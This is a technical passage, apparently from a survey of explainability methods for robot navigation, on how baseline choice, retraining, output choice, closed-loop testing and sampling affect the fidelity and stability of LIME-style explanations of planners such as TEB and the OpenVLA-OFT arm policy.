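In their tests on driving planners, Yang and colleagues filled each removed region with a baseline value and measured how far the trajectory moved, one planning step at a time. Another test could fill the region with something else, measure the car's speed instead, or let the car keep driving and record where it ends up. Any of these changes can alter which explanation scores better.

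### Filling the gap on a costmap

LIME removes an obstacle from TIAGo's costmap by replacing it with free space. A costmap can also mark cells as unknown, meaning no sensor has observed them. Depending on its settings, a planner may treat unknown cells as free, blocked, or passable at a higher cost. In the invented map with a bin and a piece of wall, replacing the bin with free space reduced the deviation from 3.0 to 0.4 metres. If the tester replaces the bin with unknown space instead and the planner treats it as blocked, the robot makes the same detour, so the deviation stays at 3.0 metres and the bin's measured effect is zero.

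Both results are correct, but they describe different situations. Replacing the bin with free space shows what the robot would do if the bin were gone, which is what a bystander wants to know. Replacing it with unknown space shows what the robot would do if it could not tell what stands there, which may matter more to an engineer who suspects a faulty sensor.

Replacing an obstacle with free space also introduces unchecked assumptions. A laser scanner cannot detect a wall hidden behind a bin, so the map may lack that wall and the planner may draw a path through it. The inflation layer also raises the cost of the cells around the bin. If the tester clears only the bin's own cells, a planner that reads those costs will still steer round the empty spot. It is safer to remove the obstacle first and then let the software compute the inflation.

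A classical planner applies the same rules to any valid map, so its response to an altered map reflects how it plans. But the altered room may be physically impossible. SLIC can split a long wall into several segments, and when LIME removes one, it tests how TEB would plan with a hole in the wall. An explanation that the robot would take a shorter route through the hole may be faithful to TEB, but it's no use to a visitor. A tester can avoid most of these rooms by treating each object as one segment and removing only objects that a person could carry away.

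### When a trained planner meets a grey patch

Suppose a driving planner was trained on ordinary camera images, and a tester covers a pedestrian with a grey rectangle. If the planned trajectory changes, the cause may be the missing pedestrian or the rectangle, which is unlike anything in the training images. Researchers call inputs that differ from the training data in this way out-of-distribution.

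Even in a very simple system, the choice of replacement can change which pixel looks more important. Suppose the output is three times the brightness of one pixel plus the brightness of a second, and their brightness values are 0.2 and 0.9. Setting each pixel to zero changes the output by 0.6 and 0.9, so the second pixel looks more important. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first pixel looks more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result for linear models. Methods such as RISE get the best possible deletion score when pixels are replaced with zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad get it when noise is added.

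They also ran the deletion test on a standard image classifier with more than 15 attribution methods and 11 replacements, including noise, single values and local averages. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. The insertion test gave more stable rankings, but about 80 per cent of its score came from out-of-distribution images, because it starts with an image made up only of the replacement. Methods score well on this test if they quickly bring the image closer to the training data. For deletion, about 80 per cent of the score came from images still close to the training data.

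Picard and colleagues found that, among existing replacements, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Filling the gap with realistic content does not solve the problem, because it can restore what was removed. Their example is a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow in the background. A generative model that repaints the snow paints more snow, and if it repaints the dog, it may paint snow there too. The same could happen on a costmap, where a program that fills a gap in a wall with the most plausible content would put the wall back.

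One proposed replacement is an image computed separately for each classifier so that the layer just before the output receives no signal. It removed information more efficiently while staying closer to the training data. A planner, however, still produces some motion when its input contains no information. If a driving planner goes straight by default and the real trajectory is also straight, even an empty set of regions will look sufficient.

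### Retraining, and the objection to it

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make the altered images familiar to the network with a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). ROAR uses the explanation to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked share with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the explanation found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

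Removing pixels can lower a network's accuracy largely because the altered images are unfamiliar to it. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random, a network trained on intact ImageNet photographs classified only 0.5 per cent of the images correctly. Networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53 per cent, compared with 76.68 per cent for intact images. Under ROAR, many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

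Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the explanation describes the original network, not the retrained one, but argued that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a different way of choosing replacements, argues that ROAR is more a measure of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose a driving planner stops because it detects red traffic lights. A new planner trained on images without the lights may learn to stop when the cars beside it stop. It would drive almost as well, so ROAR would rate the lights as unimportant, even though the original planner depends on them.

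The same problem appears in an example that Hooker and colleagues used to support retraining. They generated artificial data with 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero. Only four features therefore carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed the other twelve first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model soon fell. With retraining it stayed the same until all twelve were gone, and they concluded that ROAR had correctly exposed the bad ranking.

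However, all 16 features also contain the shared noise $\eta$. A least-squares model will generally give weight to the twelve uninformative features because it can use them to subtract this noise from the other four, so the original model does depend on them. The test without retraining correctly measured this dependence, while ROAR correctly measured how informative the features are in the data.

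A map's shape can also improve its ROAR result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed finished attribution maps with a simple blur, which had no access to the classifier and so could not add information about it. The blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. They also removed pixels without using any explanation. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71 per cent after removing a random half of the pixels, but only 28 per cent after removing one random rectangle of the same total area. Comparisons between LIME's compact patches and a speckled gradient map therefore call for caution, because the patches may have an advantage unrelated to fidelity.

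The outline of the removed area can reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), a network given only the masks, with no image content, extracted almost as much information about the class as the altered images contained. The paper proposes ROAD, which fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to make the outline harder to detect. But blurred maps still had an advantage under ROAD. When Song and colleagues applied the same blur, ROAD results improved in 78 of 81 comparisons.

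In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy that needs less computation. They fine-tune a copy of the network once, on images with random parts missing, and never remove more in the test than they removed in training. Because the missing parts are random, the copy can't learn anything from the shape of a particular explanation. To check the method, they added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, so they knew the correct order from best to worst. On one set of small photographs, with GradCAM maps, a perfect test would have given a rank correlation of −1 when the most important pixels were removed. Their test gave −0.60, the ordinary removal test 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so the last two tended to rate the noisier explanations as better. With another attribution method on the same photographs, their test reached −1.00. The known order assumes that the explanation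 was good before they added noise, and the fine-tuned copy is still a different network from the original.

A developer can avoid the second network by training the original to handle missing input. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a language model with random words masked, without a loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. A robot developer could likewise train a planner with random parts of its input missing and deploy that planner. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) suggests also checking whether the network's response to an altered image still depends on the internal features that produced the original answer. TEB needs none of these remedies because it has no training data that a map could differ from.

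### Route, speed, turning, or any path at all

LIME can explain any number that a tester computes from the planner's output. The TIAGo pictures explain the deviation from the global plan, but a planner also determines how fast the robot drives and turns, and sometimes it finds no path. Explaining each of these outputs can produce a different picture of the same scene.

Suppose a box stands on the route and a person stands beside it. The planner steers round the box at full speed, and it slows down near people without changing the route.

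| On the map | Deviation (summed, in metres) | Speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| box and person | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| box only | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| person only | 0 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0 | 0.8 |

In a picture of the deviation, the box scores 1.2 and the person scores zero, while in a picture of the speed, the box scores zero and the person scores −0.5. LIME's linear formula fits both outputs perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1 for both. In a deletion test on the deviation, removing the box first gives an area of 0.25, and removing the person first gives 0.75. If the test measures the loss of speed instead, the two areas swap. Each picture therefore gets the best possible result on its own output and the worst on the other, although neither contains an error. A viewer who wonders why the robot is so slow and sees only the deviation picture will blame the box or conclude that the robot did not notice the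 person.

Yang and colleagues' distance between trajectories would detect both effects if each point of the trajectory corresponds to a fixed time, because a slower robot falls behind its original positions. But it would not separate them, because the box and the person would both get a score and the picture could not show which one made the robot slow down.

The deviation has a more serious flaw when a person makes the robot stop, because it can be zero with or without them. If a person steps onto the route and TEB plans a short path that ends in front of them, every point of that path lies on the global plan, so the deviation is zero. Without the person, the robot follows the global plan and the deviation is also zero. The person therefore gets no colour, even though they are the only reason the robot stopped. Even when the path leaves the route, a shorter path can have a smaller deviation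 just because it has fewer points to add up.

Turning rate is useful because it describes what bystanders see when TIAGo rotates in front of a chair. But it can be positive or negative, so effects in opposite directions can cancel. If one box would turn the robot left and another would turn it equally to the right, the robot drives straight on and its turning rate is zero. Both boxes matter, but the usual deletion score is undefined here because it divides by the turning rate on the real map.

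When a planner fails, the natural output to measure is whether a path exists. The motion-planning experts often investigated such failures by removing constraints. But this output has only two values, so in many scenes, such as the doorway blocked by two chairs, removing any one obstacle doesn't change it.

### One planning step or the whole drive

The tests described so far are open-loop. The input is changed and the planner produces one new plan, but the robot doesn't carry out that plan, so it can't affect the next input. Yang and colleagues also used open-loop tests, with recorded driving. In a closed-loop test, the robot acts on each plan, receives new sensor readings from its new position, and plans again.

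Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same two obstacles in opposite orders. One obstacle may bend the local plan sharply for a moment, after which the robot returns to its route and arrives as it would have anyway. Another may turn the robot by only a few degrees, but at the point where it has to choose between two doorways. The open-loop test scores the first obstacle higher, while a closed-loop test of which doorway the robot uses scores the second higher.

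Closed-loop tests are hard to run safely on a real robot. If the tester deletes a chair from the map but leaves it in the room, the robot may drive into it. A simulator avoids the damage, but the tester still has to decide whether to remove the chair from the simulated room or only from the robot's map. The first option shows how the chair's presence affects the drive, while the second shows what happens when the robot fails to detect the chair, possibly including a collision.

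### Running a robot arm again with parts of its input missing

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) ran closed-loop tests on OpenVLA-OFT, a trained policy that outputs movements for a robot arm. They used 30 tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The policy takes four types of input: images from an external camera, images from a wrist camera, readings of the arm's own state, and a written instruction.

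For each task, Kim and Park recorded one successful run and divided it into phases wherever the arm's movements changed abruptly. The policy plans eight actions at a time, so they shifted each boundary to the nearest moment when the policy reads its inputs. This gave three to six phases per task. They then paired every phase with every input type, so one unit might be the wrist camera during the second phase.

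To test a set of units, they started the task again from the same position and replaced every input outside the set. The main replacement was an average camera image, an average state of the arm, or an empty instruction. The simulator produced new images as the arm moved, so an early mistake affected everything the policy received later. If $S$ is the set of units that keep their real input, $\tau^S$ is the resulting run, and $Y$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failure, the output to explain is the expected success,

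$$V(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y(\tau^S)\big].$$

Each unit's score is its Shapley value for $V$, estimated from 128 random orders. This estimation takes thousands of simulated runs per task. To check the estimate, Kim and Park built three versions of an artificial game small enough to compute the exact values. With 128 orders, the mean error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the exact values was above 0.89 in all three. These results support the sampling procedure but do not show that an average image is a fair replacement for a real one.

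The scores changed considerably during a run. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important type of input changed at least once from one phase to the next. In one group of tasks, the instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and the arm's state became more important later. A picture of a single decision would not show this change.

Kim and Park then tested the rankings with closed-loop versions of deletion and insertion, using the one to five highest-ranked units. Their deletion score measures how much success falls, so a higher score is better, unlike in Yang and colleagues' tests. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

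| How the units were ranked | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 (0.746 to 0.861) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.163) |
| Shapley values within one phase at a time | 0.796 (0.743 to 0.846) | 0.082 (0.035 to 0.144) |
| Success lost when one unit is replaced | 0.780 (0.697 to 0.851) | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035) |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 (0.548 to 0.777) | 0.030 (0.002 to 0.062) |
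| Random order | 0.278 (0.228 to 0.325) | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.009) |

The comparison with the immediate change in the action is the most relevant to open-loop pictures. IMPACT-VLA did better on both tests, and Kim and Park found that the differences within tasks were statistically clear. The inputs that change the next movement most are therefore not always those the arm needs to finish its task. But the comparison favours IMPACT-VLA, because its scores and the tests use the same output and replacement. The immediate-change method measures effects on the next movement, and its lower result does not make it wrong about those effects.

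Most of the gain on deletion seems to come from running the task again and measuring success, since replacing one unit at a time already reaches 0.780. IMPACT-VLA has no clear advantage over that simpler method on deletion but does better on insertion, possibly because replacing one unit at a time misses redundant inputs. It also has no clear advantage over Shapley values computed within one phase at a time. Insertion scores are low for every method because the arm rarely succeeds when only a few units keep their real input, and even the best five units are usually not enough. The scores can still help to rank the methods.

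Kim and Park also recomputed the scores with grey, blurred and noisy camera images. The rank correlation between any two of the four replacements was 0.734 to 0.816, and the three highest-ranked units overlapped by 86 to 93 per cent. This is much more reassuring than the unstable deletion rankings for image classifiers, but the comparison is loose because Picard and colleagues compared rankings of attribution methods, while Kim and Park compared rankings of inputs from one method. Kim and Park also describe only one replacement for the arm's state and one for the instruction, which probably makes the agreement look higher. They recommend relying more on the order of the units than on the exact scores, which depended on the replacement.

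Kim and Park's closed-loop runs also show how the choice of output interacts with the time span. For some pairs of inputs, the later one could partly make up for the loss of the earlier one. Among the pairs that seemed redundant, replacing the earlier input made the arm's average distance from its original path grow from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres. Yet by their criteria, the later input helped rescue the task in 81.3 per cent of the cases they analysed, and in 62.5 per cent it did so without bringing the arm back to its original path. A tester would therefore find that the earlier input has a large effect on the arm's path, but might find almost no effect on task success.

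These results come from one policy in simulation, with phases based on a single successful run per task. The units are types of input over time, so the scores show when the wrist camera matters but not which object in its image matters. For a wheeled robot, a tester could keep the closed-loop method but pair each phase of a drive with each obstacle, instead of each type of input. In the scene with two doorways, the bin would probably matter while TIAGo is choosing a doorway, and hardly at all once it has driven through the left one.

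## How stable are the explanations, and how stable should they be?

The bin's colour should fade once TIAGo has driven through the left doorway. But colours can also change when neither the robot nor the bin has moved. LIME picks its altered maps at random, so a second run on the same costmap can give different coefficients. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design for this reason. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes an earlier test on images in which LIME coloured the patches differently from run to run.

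The picture alone doesn't show whether a colour changed because of the scene or the random draw, but a tester can find out by changing one at a time.

### Five sources of change

| What may change the colours | What to hold fixed | What to repeat or vary |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's choice of altered maps | map, segments, planner | the random draw of altered maps |
| Randomness in the planner | map, segments, list of altered maps | planning on each altered map |
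| Segmentation | map, planner | the settings or the algorithm that cuts the map |
| Sensor noise | room, robot's position, planner | the sensor recording |
| The robot's movement | room, identity of each object | successive maps along the drive |

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) isolate the effect of LIME's random sampling on explanations of image classifiers by keeping the segmentation fixed and repeating only the sampling. *Inpainting Insights* computed ten explanations for each of 100 images. On a small costmap, a tester can eliminate sampling variation by fitting LIME's formula to every combination of segments, which gives the same coefficients every time. Any remaining variation must come from one of the other four sources.

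Segmentation needs separate treatment because it changes what the scores refer to. SLIC's settings include the approximate number of segments and their compactness. If one setting gives a cupboard a single segment and another splits it in two, the coefficients cannot be compared one by one. In *ExpLIMEable*, Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues built a tool for comparing LIME pictures of brain scans under four segmentation algorithms, including SLIC. They point out that a large segment can hide differences between the regions inside it. For a costmap, the tester can colour each cell by its segment's score and compare the average colour over each real object.

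Sensor noise can change the segments too, since SLIC runs on the noisy map. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, added slight noise to pictures of handwritten digits. The classifier's confidence barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably. The noise affected every method they tested on the digits. It affected LIME most, which they attributed to LIME's reliance on a few image patches. A tester can measure how much of such a change comes from the segments by computing the noisy map's explanation twice, once with new segments and once with those of the clean map.

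Movement is the hardest source to isolate because the robot's position and velocity change at the same time as the local plan covers a new stretch of floor and objects enter and leave the local costmap. If the map is centred on the robot, objects also shift within the picture, so the tester has to match them by their position in the room. According to *AutoLIME and PWA LIME towards robust explanations of deep dynamical models*, explanation methods such as LIME are not yet widely used for systems that change over time.

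### Why the planner had to be deterministic

Halilović and Krivić chose TEB and ruled out DWA and RRT, which they class as sampling-based planners. DWA (the dynamic window approach) tries a set of speeds and turning rates and picks the best combination. RRT (rapidly-exploring random tree) grows a tree of random points through free space until it reaches the goal. They ruled these out because LIME has to attribute every change in the path to the obstacles. If the planner can return two different paths for the same map, the regression will assign some of that chance variation to whichever obstacles happened to be missing.

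Any planner meets the requirement if the same input always gives the same path. A version of DWA that tries the same grid of speeds each time would qualify. Even a planner without any random component can fail if it starts each computation from its previous path, so the tester has to reset it before every run.

Halilović and Krivić left random planners to future work, but repeated planning offers a way to handle them. The tester plans $q$ times on each altered map and gives LIME the average deviation. Suppose the deviation on any one map varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, independently from run to run. If LIME uses all combinations of obstacles with equal weight, $n$ maps in total, the planner's randomness gives each coefficient a standard error of

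$$\text{SE}(w_i)=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{nq}} .$$

In the earlier map with three obstacles, A and B block a passage and the small box C adds 0.2 metres. Including or removing each obstacle gives eight maps. If $\sigma$ is half a metre and the planner runs once on each map, the standard error of C's estimated effect is 0.35 metres. This is larger than the effect itself, so the box could easily be coloured red. With 20 runs per map, the standard error falls to 0.08 metres, and an estimate of 0.2 metres has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.05 to 0.35. The picture could then leave any segment uncoloured if its interval includes zero.

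An average can obscure what the planner does. If the robot passes a bin on the left half the time, deviating by 1 metre, and on the right the other half, deviating by 3 metres, the average deviation of 2 metres describes neither path. In that case it is better to explain how often the robot passes on the left. Fixing the planner's random seed makes the output repeatable, but the picture then describes only one random run, and the same random numbers can produce a very different search tree once an obstacle is removed.

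### Measuring agreement between runs

Suppose LIME runs $m$ times on the same map and $w_i^{(r)}$ is the coefficient of segment $i$ in run $r$. The simplest measure is the variance of each coefficient around its mean $\bar w_i$,

$$s_i^2=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\big(w_i^{(r)}-\bar w_i\big)^2 .$$

The square root of the variance is in the same unit as the deviation, so it can be used to estimate how often a segment changes colour. If a segment's coefficients average 0.1 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and roughly follow a bell curve, the segment is green (positive) in about 70 per cent of runs and red (negative) in the rest.

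A viewer mostly notices which obstacles stand out, so another approach compares the top $k$ segments, ranked by the size of the coefficient. The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of segments in both, divided by the number in either:

$$J(F_a,F_b)=\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{|F_a\cup F_b|}.$$

Suppose the top two obstacles in five runs are AB, AB, AC, AB and BC. Of the ten pairs of runs, three match exactly and have an overlap of 1. The other seven share one obstacle out of three, for an overlap of one third. The mean overlap is $(3+7/3)/10$, or about 0.53.

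Whether 0.53 is good depends on the number of obstacles. If A, B and C are the only ones, any two sets of two share at least one obstacle, and sets picked at random would have an average overlap of 0.56, so the five runs agree no better than chance. If the map has ten segments, random sets would average only 0.14, and 0.53 is well above chance. A published overlap is therefore hard to interpret without $k$ and the number of segments.

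The Jaccard overlap ignores order within the top set, while a rank correlation takes it into account. Kendall's $\tau$ looks at every pair of segments and checks whether two runs put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ pairs in the opposite order and no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Compared with the ranking A, B, C, both B, A, C and A, C, B have a $\tau$ of one third. The Jaccard overlap of the top two items is 1 for B, A, C, which keeps the same pair, but one third for A, C, B, which replaces B with C. The second swap matters more for a picture that highlights two obstacles, because it changes which ones are highlighted. If the ranking uses size alone, neither measure would change when a strong segment switched from green to red.

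*Inpainting Insights* used a related measure, Kendall's $W$, which shows how closely many rankings agree on a scale from 0 to 1. For the ten strongest segments of each image, ordinary LIME averaged 0.889, and two variants that fill the gaps with generated image content averaged 0.852 and 0.723. Ignoring ties, the standard conversion turns 0.889 over ten runs into an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.88 between two runs, which is the measure used in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. LIME's random draw therefore need not change the rankings much, at least for the strongest segments of ordinary images.

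### Two indices made for LIME

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed a pair of measures for repeated runs. Their variables stability index (VSI) applies when LIME keeps only $p$ features in each explanation. It is the average share of features that two runs have in common:

$$\text{VSI}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{p}.$$

For the five runs above, VSI is 0.65, higher than the Jaccard overlap because it divides by two obstacles instead of three. Random selection would give 0.67 with three obstacles and 0.20 with ten segments. If LIME gives every segment a coefficient, as it may on a costmap, all runs contain the same segments and VSI is always 1. In that case, the tester has to pick a top set of segments before computing VSI.

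Their coefficients stability index (CSI) asks whether the coefficients agree. For each feature and run, it computes a 95 per cent confidence interval,

$$w_i^{(r)}\pm 1.96\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}\big(w_i^{(r)}\big)},$$

where the variance comes from the theory of weighted ridge regression, the kind of linear fit LIME uses here. The index is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, averaged over the features.

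Visani and colleagues tried both indices on a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. They ran LIME ten times on one applicant, keeping seven of 20 features each time. With suitable settings, the explanations were consistent and both indices were high. They also tried a poor choice of ridge penalty and kernel width, which controls how quickly LIME's weights fall with distance from the real input. Each run then gave a different explanation, and the indices reflected the inconsistency.

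CSI can overstate stability when LIME can use only a few altered maps, because fewer maps give wider intervals, which overlap more easily. If a bin's coefficient is 2.0 in one run and −1.0 in another, each with a standard error of 1.0, the intervals overlap between 0.04 and 0.96. CSI counts the pair as stable, although the bin is bright green in one picture and red in the other. The variance of the coefficients would show this difference.

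Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, instead asked how far down the ranking a reader can trust the order. They ran each explainer 50 times per input and estimated the distribution of each feature's scores. For two distributions with densities $p$ and $q$, their distance is

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if the top $k$ features all stay at least a chosen distance apart. On four datasets of tables, including medical and customer records, SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, generally had a longer reliable ranking than LIME. Both did better than randomly generated scores.

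This would suit a costmap, because the program could colour only the obstacles whose rank is reliable. But a short reliable ranking doesn't always mean a poor explanation. In the map with the blocked passage, A and B have exactly the same effect, so LIME's random draw decides which comes first. More sampling won't settle the order, and a picture that colours both the same green is correct.

### Runs can agree and still be wrong

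Visani and colleagues warn that agreement between runs does not show that the explanations are close to the model. In the earlier example of a barrier in six patches, about one map in 64 opens the passage. If none of the runs includes such a map, they all leave the barrier uncoloured and therefore agree.

| Altered maps per run | Runs that miss the barrier | Pairs of runs that agree on whether to colour it |
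|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 75% |
| 50 | 45% | 50% |
| 300 | 1% | 98% |

As the number of maps per run increases, agreement between runs falls before it rises. With ten maps, most runs agree because they make the same mistake. Increasing the number to 50 makes LIME more likely to find the barrier, but a tester who compared only those two settings would conclude that extra sampling makes LIME less stable. Adding still more samples eventually increases agreement, but takes more planning time. Agarwal and colleagues showed that their LIME variant's explanation converges as the number of samples grows. Under their bound, halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many samples.

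### Measuring the effect of small changes in the scene

Repeated runs on one map can't show what happens when a sensor reading changes slightly. For that, Yeh and colleagues defined maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\rVert .$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide by the size of the change in the input, which gives the local Lipschitz ratio,

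$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\rVert}{\lVert y-x\rVert}.$$

They say that no single value of this ratio is ideal and use it only to compare methods. Estimating either quantity requires searching for the worst nearby input, so a brief search can make an explanation look more stable than it is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to compute. The shorter search favours LIME, so its poor results on the digits are more convincing.

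On a costmap, LIME's random choice of which segments to remove can badly distort the Lipschitz ratio, especially when the input changes only slightly. If that choice alone changes the coefficients by 0.3 metres, it contributes 3 to the ratio when an obstacle moves ten centimetres and 30 when the obstacle moves one centimetre. Removing the same combinations of segments in both scenes, or computing all the combinations, avoids this. It also makes sense to measure the change in the input as the distance an obstacle moves, because the difference between two grids of cost values depends on the obstacle's width.

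Both measures have a more basic problem, which Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, raised for classifiers. They assume that similar inputs make the system behave similarly. Where the system's behaviour differs, a faithful explanation should differ as well. The paper therefore proposes relative stability, which in one version divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output:

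$$\max_{x'}\frac{\big\lVert (e_x-e_{x'})/e_x\big\rVert_p}{\max\big(\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_p,\ \epsilon\big)} .$$

Here $e_x$ is the explanation for input $x$, $h(x)$ is the classifier's output before it settles on a class, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Another version divides by the change in a network's internal layers, so it can detect when the network reached the same answer in a different way. Higher values mean less stability. In tests on three datasets of personal records, none of the seven explanation methods was completely stable, and SmoothGrad was the most stable.

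Two details need changing for a planner. The numerator divides each score's change by the original score, so it is undefined when a segment scores zero, and many segments on a costmap score close to zero. The definition also compares only inputs that receive the same predicted class. For a planner, these would be scenes in which the robot passes an obstacle on the same side, which leaves out the scenes where its behaviour changes most.

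*From Movements to Metrics* (2024) applies relative stability to a network that recognises human activities from skeleton motion. It measures relative input stability separately for joints, velocities and bones. A tester could likewise vary a planner's map, velocity and global plan one at a time.

### When the robot switches sides

Suppose a bin stands in a corridor with a gap on each side, and the planner sends the robot through the wider gap. A table further along on the right affects the robot only if it passes the bin on the right. At first the left gap is slightly wider. Then someone pushes the bin five centimetres to the left, and the right gap becomes the wider one.

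| Obstacles on the map | Deviation, left gap wider (m) | Deviation, right gap wider (m) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| table only | 0 | 0 |
| bin only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| bin and table | 1.0 | 2.5 |

With equal weights on all four maps, LIME's value for the bin rises from 1.0 to 1.75 after the push, and its value for the table rises from 0 to 0.75. The table turns green although nobody touched it. This change is correct because the table now makes the robot's detour longer.

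By the usual measures this looks like severe instability. The explanation changes by 1.06 metres (the square root of 0.75² + 0.75²), and the Lipschitz ratio is about 21. In a scene far from any switching point, the same push changes the deviation by only 0.05 metres, but random sampling changes the explanation by 0.3 metres. This second explanation is more stable by both maximum sensitivity and the Lipschitz ratio. Dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the deviation instead, which is a simplified form of relative stability, puts the two cases in the right order, with a ratio of 0.7 for the faithful jump and 6 for the sampling noise.

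A picture that always gave the bin 1.0 and the table 0 would be perfectly stable. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation like this has the best possible sensitivity whatever the system does, but is useless. In the example, the picture's infidelity over the four equally likely removals is zero before the push and 1.69 after it, compared with 0.28 for LIME after the push.

Making an explanation more stable can also make it more faithful. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an explanation over slightly altered inputs often improved both stability and fidelity. For plain gradients on handwritten digits, this smoothing cut sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They also proved that smoothing lowers infidelity when the system responds to alterations in much the same way at neighbouring inputs and the explanation varies more than it should.

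That reasoning fails at a switching point, because the system's own response changes there. Averaging the two pictures of the corridor gives the bin 1.375 and the table 0.375 in both scenes. This raises the mean infidelity from 0.14 to 0.49 and colours the table pale green even when it has no effect. The robustness guarantee that Agarwal and colleagues proved for SmoothGrad and their LIME variant doesn't cover this case either, because it requires a limit on how steeply the output can change. Averaging over successive frames has a similar drawback. The robot in *NavPatch* can travel about 80 centimetres while it receives five maps, so an average over them would cover that whole distance. The colours would still partly describe the left-hand path after the robot had committed to the right-hand one.

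Some switches should leave the picture unchanged. If the corridor contains only the bin, the deviation is 1.0 metre on either side, so a map of the deviation correctly stays the same when the robot changes sides. A map that explains which side the robot chose would have to show something different.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be robust when the system itself isn't. They answered that it depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging the system needs to see its erratic dependencies, while someone who wants to understand its general behaviour needs the influences that persist across similar inputs. An engineer should therefore see the table turn green. A visitor might be better served by a picture that marks the bin, with a note that the two gaps are nearly equal, so a small shift could send the robot the other way. We can get that information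 by planning on several slightly shifted maps and counting how often the robot goes each way, but not by averaging the colours.

### Which comparisons are fair

Two explanation methods should be tested on the same planner and the same scenes. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves for several methods, including SHAP and RISE, that smoother systems allow more robust explanations. A method tested in an empty hall, where the path changes gradually, will therefore tend to look more stable than one tested among doorways. Both methods should also use the same segments and the same number of planner runs. Their scores should be on a common scale, because dividing every score by ten also divides the maximum sensitivity by ten without changing which obstacles stand out.

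Across repeated runs on an unchanged map with a deterministic planner, less variation in the explanations is better, as long as fidelity does not suffer. *OptiLIME* (2020) applies this condition by searching for the LIME settings that give the highest stability while keeping an adequate local fit, measured by $R^2$. However, $R^2$ alone is not enough to safeguard fidelity, as the example of the barrier in six patches showed.

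To compare maps from different scenes, the tester should first sort the pairs by whether the planner's path changed substantially. If it did not, and removing obstacles has much the same effect in both scenes, a large change in the colours suggests a fault in the explanation. If the path did change, the tester should use the fidelity tests to check that the new colours match the new behaviour, and should not subtract points for the size of the colour change.

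Ranking explanation methods by stability alone can put the most accurate one last. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes models, which are simple enough that we can tell what the correct explanation should be. LIME appeared to be the least robust of the three, but its explanations were the most accurate.

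## How much computation does an explanation need, and what does a faster one lose?

Using more altered maps makes LIME's colours steadier and helps it find barriers that a small sample misses, but the planner has to run again for each one. The quality of a picture therefore depends partly on how long someone can wait for it. An engineer studying a recorded drive can leave the computer running overnight, but the colours on a live display have to be ready before TIAGo's path is out of date.

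### Where the time goes

For LIME and similar methods with $N$ altered maps, the total time is

$$T=t_{\text{seg}}+N\,(t_{\text{prep}}+t_{\text{plan}})+t_{\text{fit}} .$$

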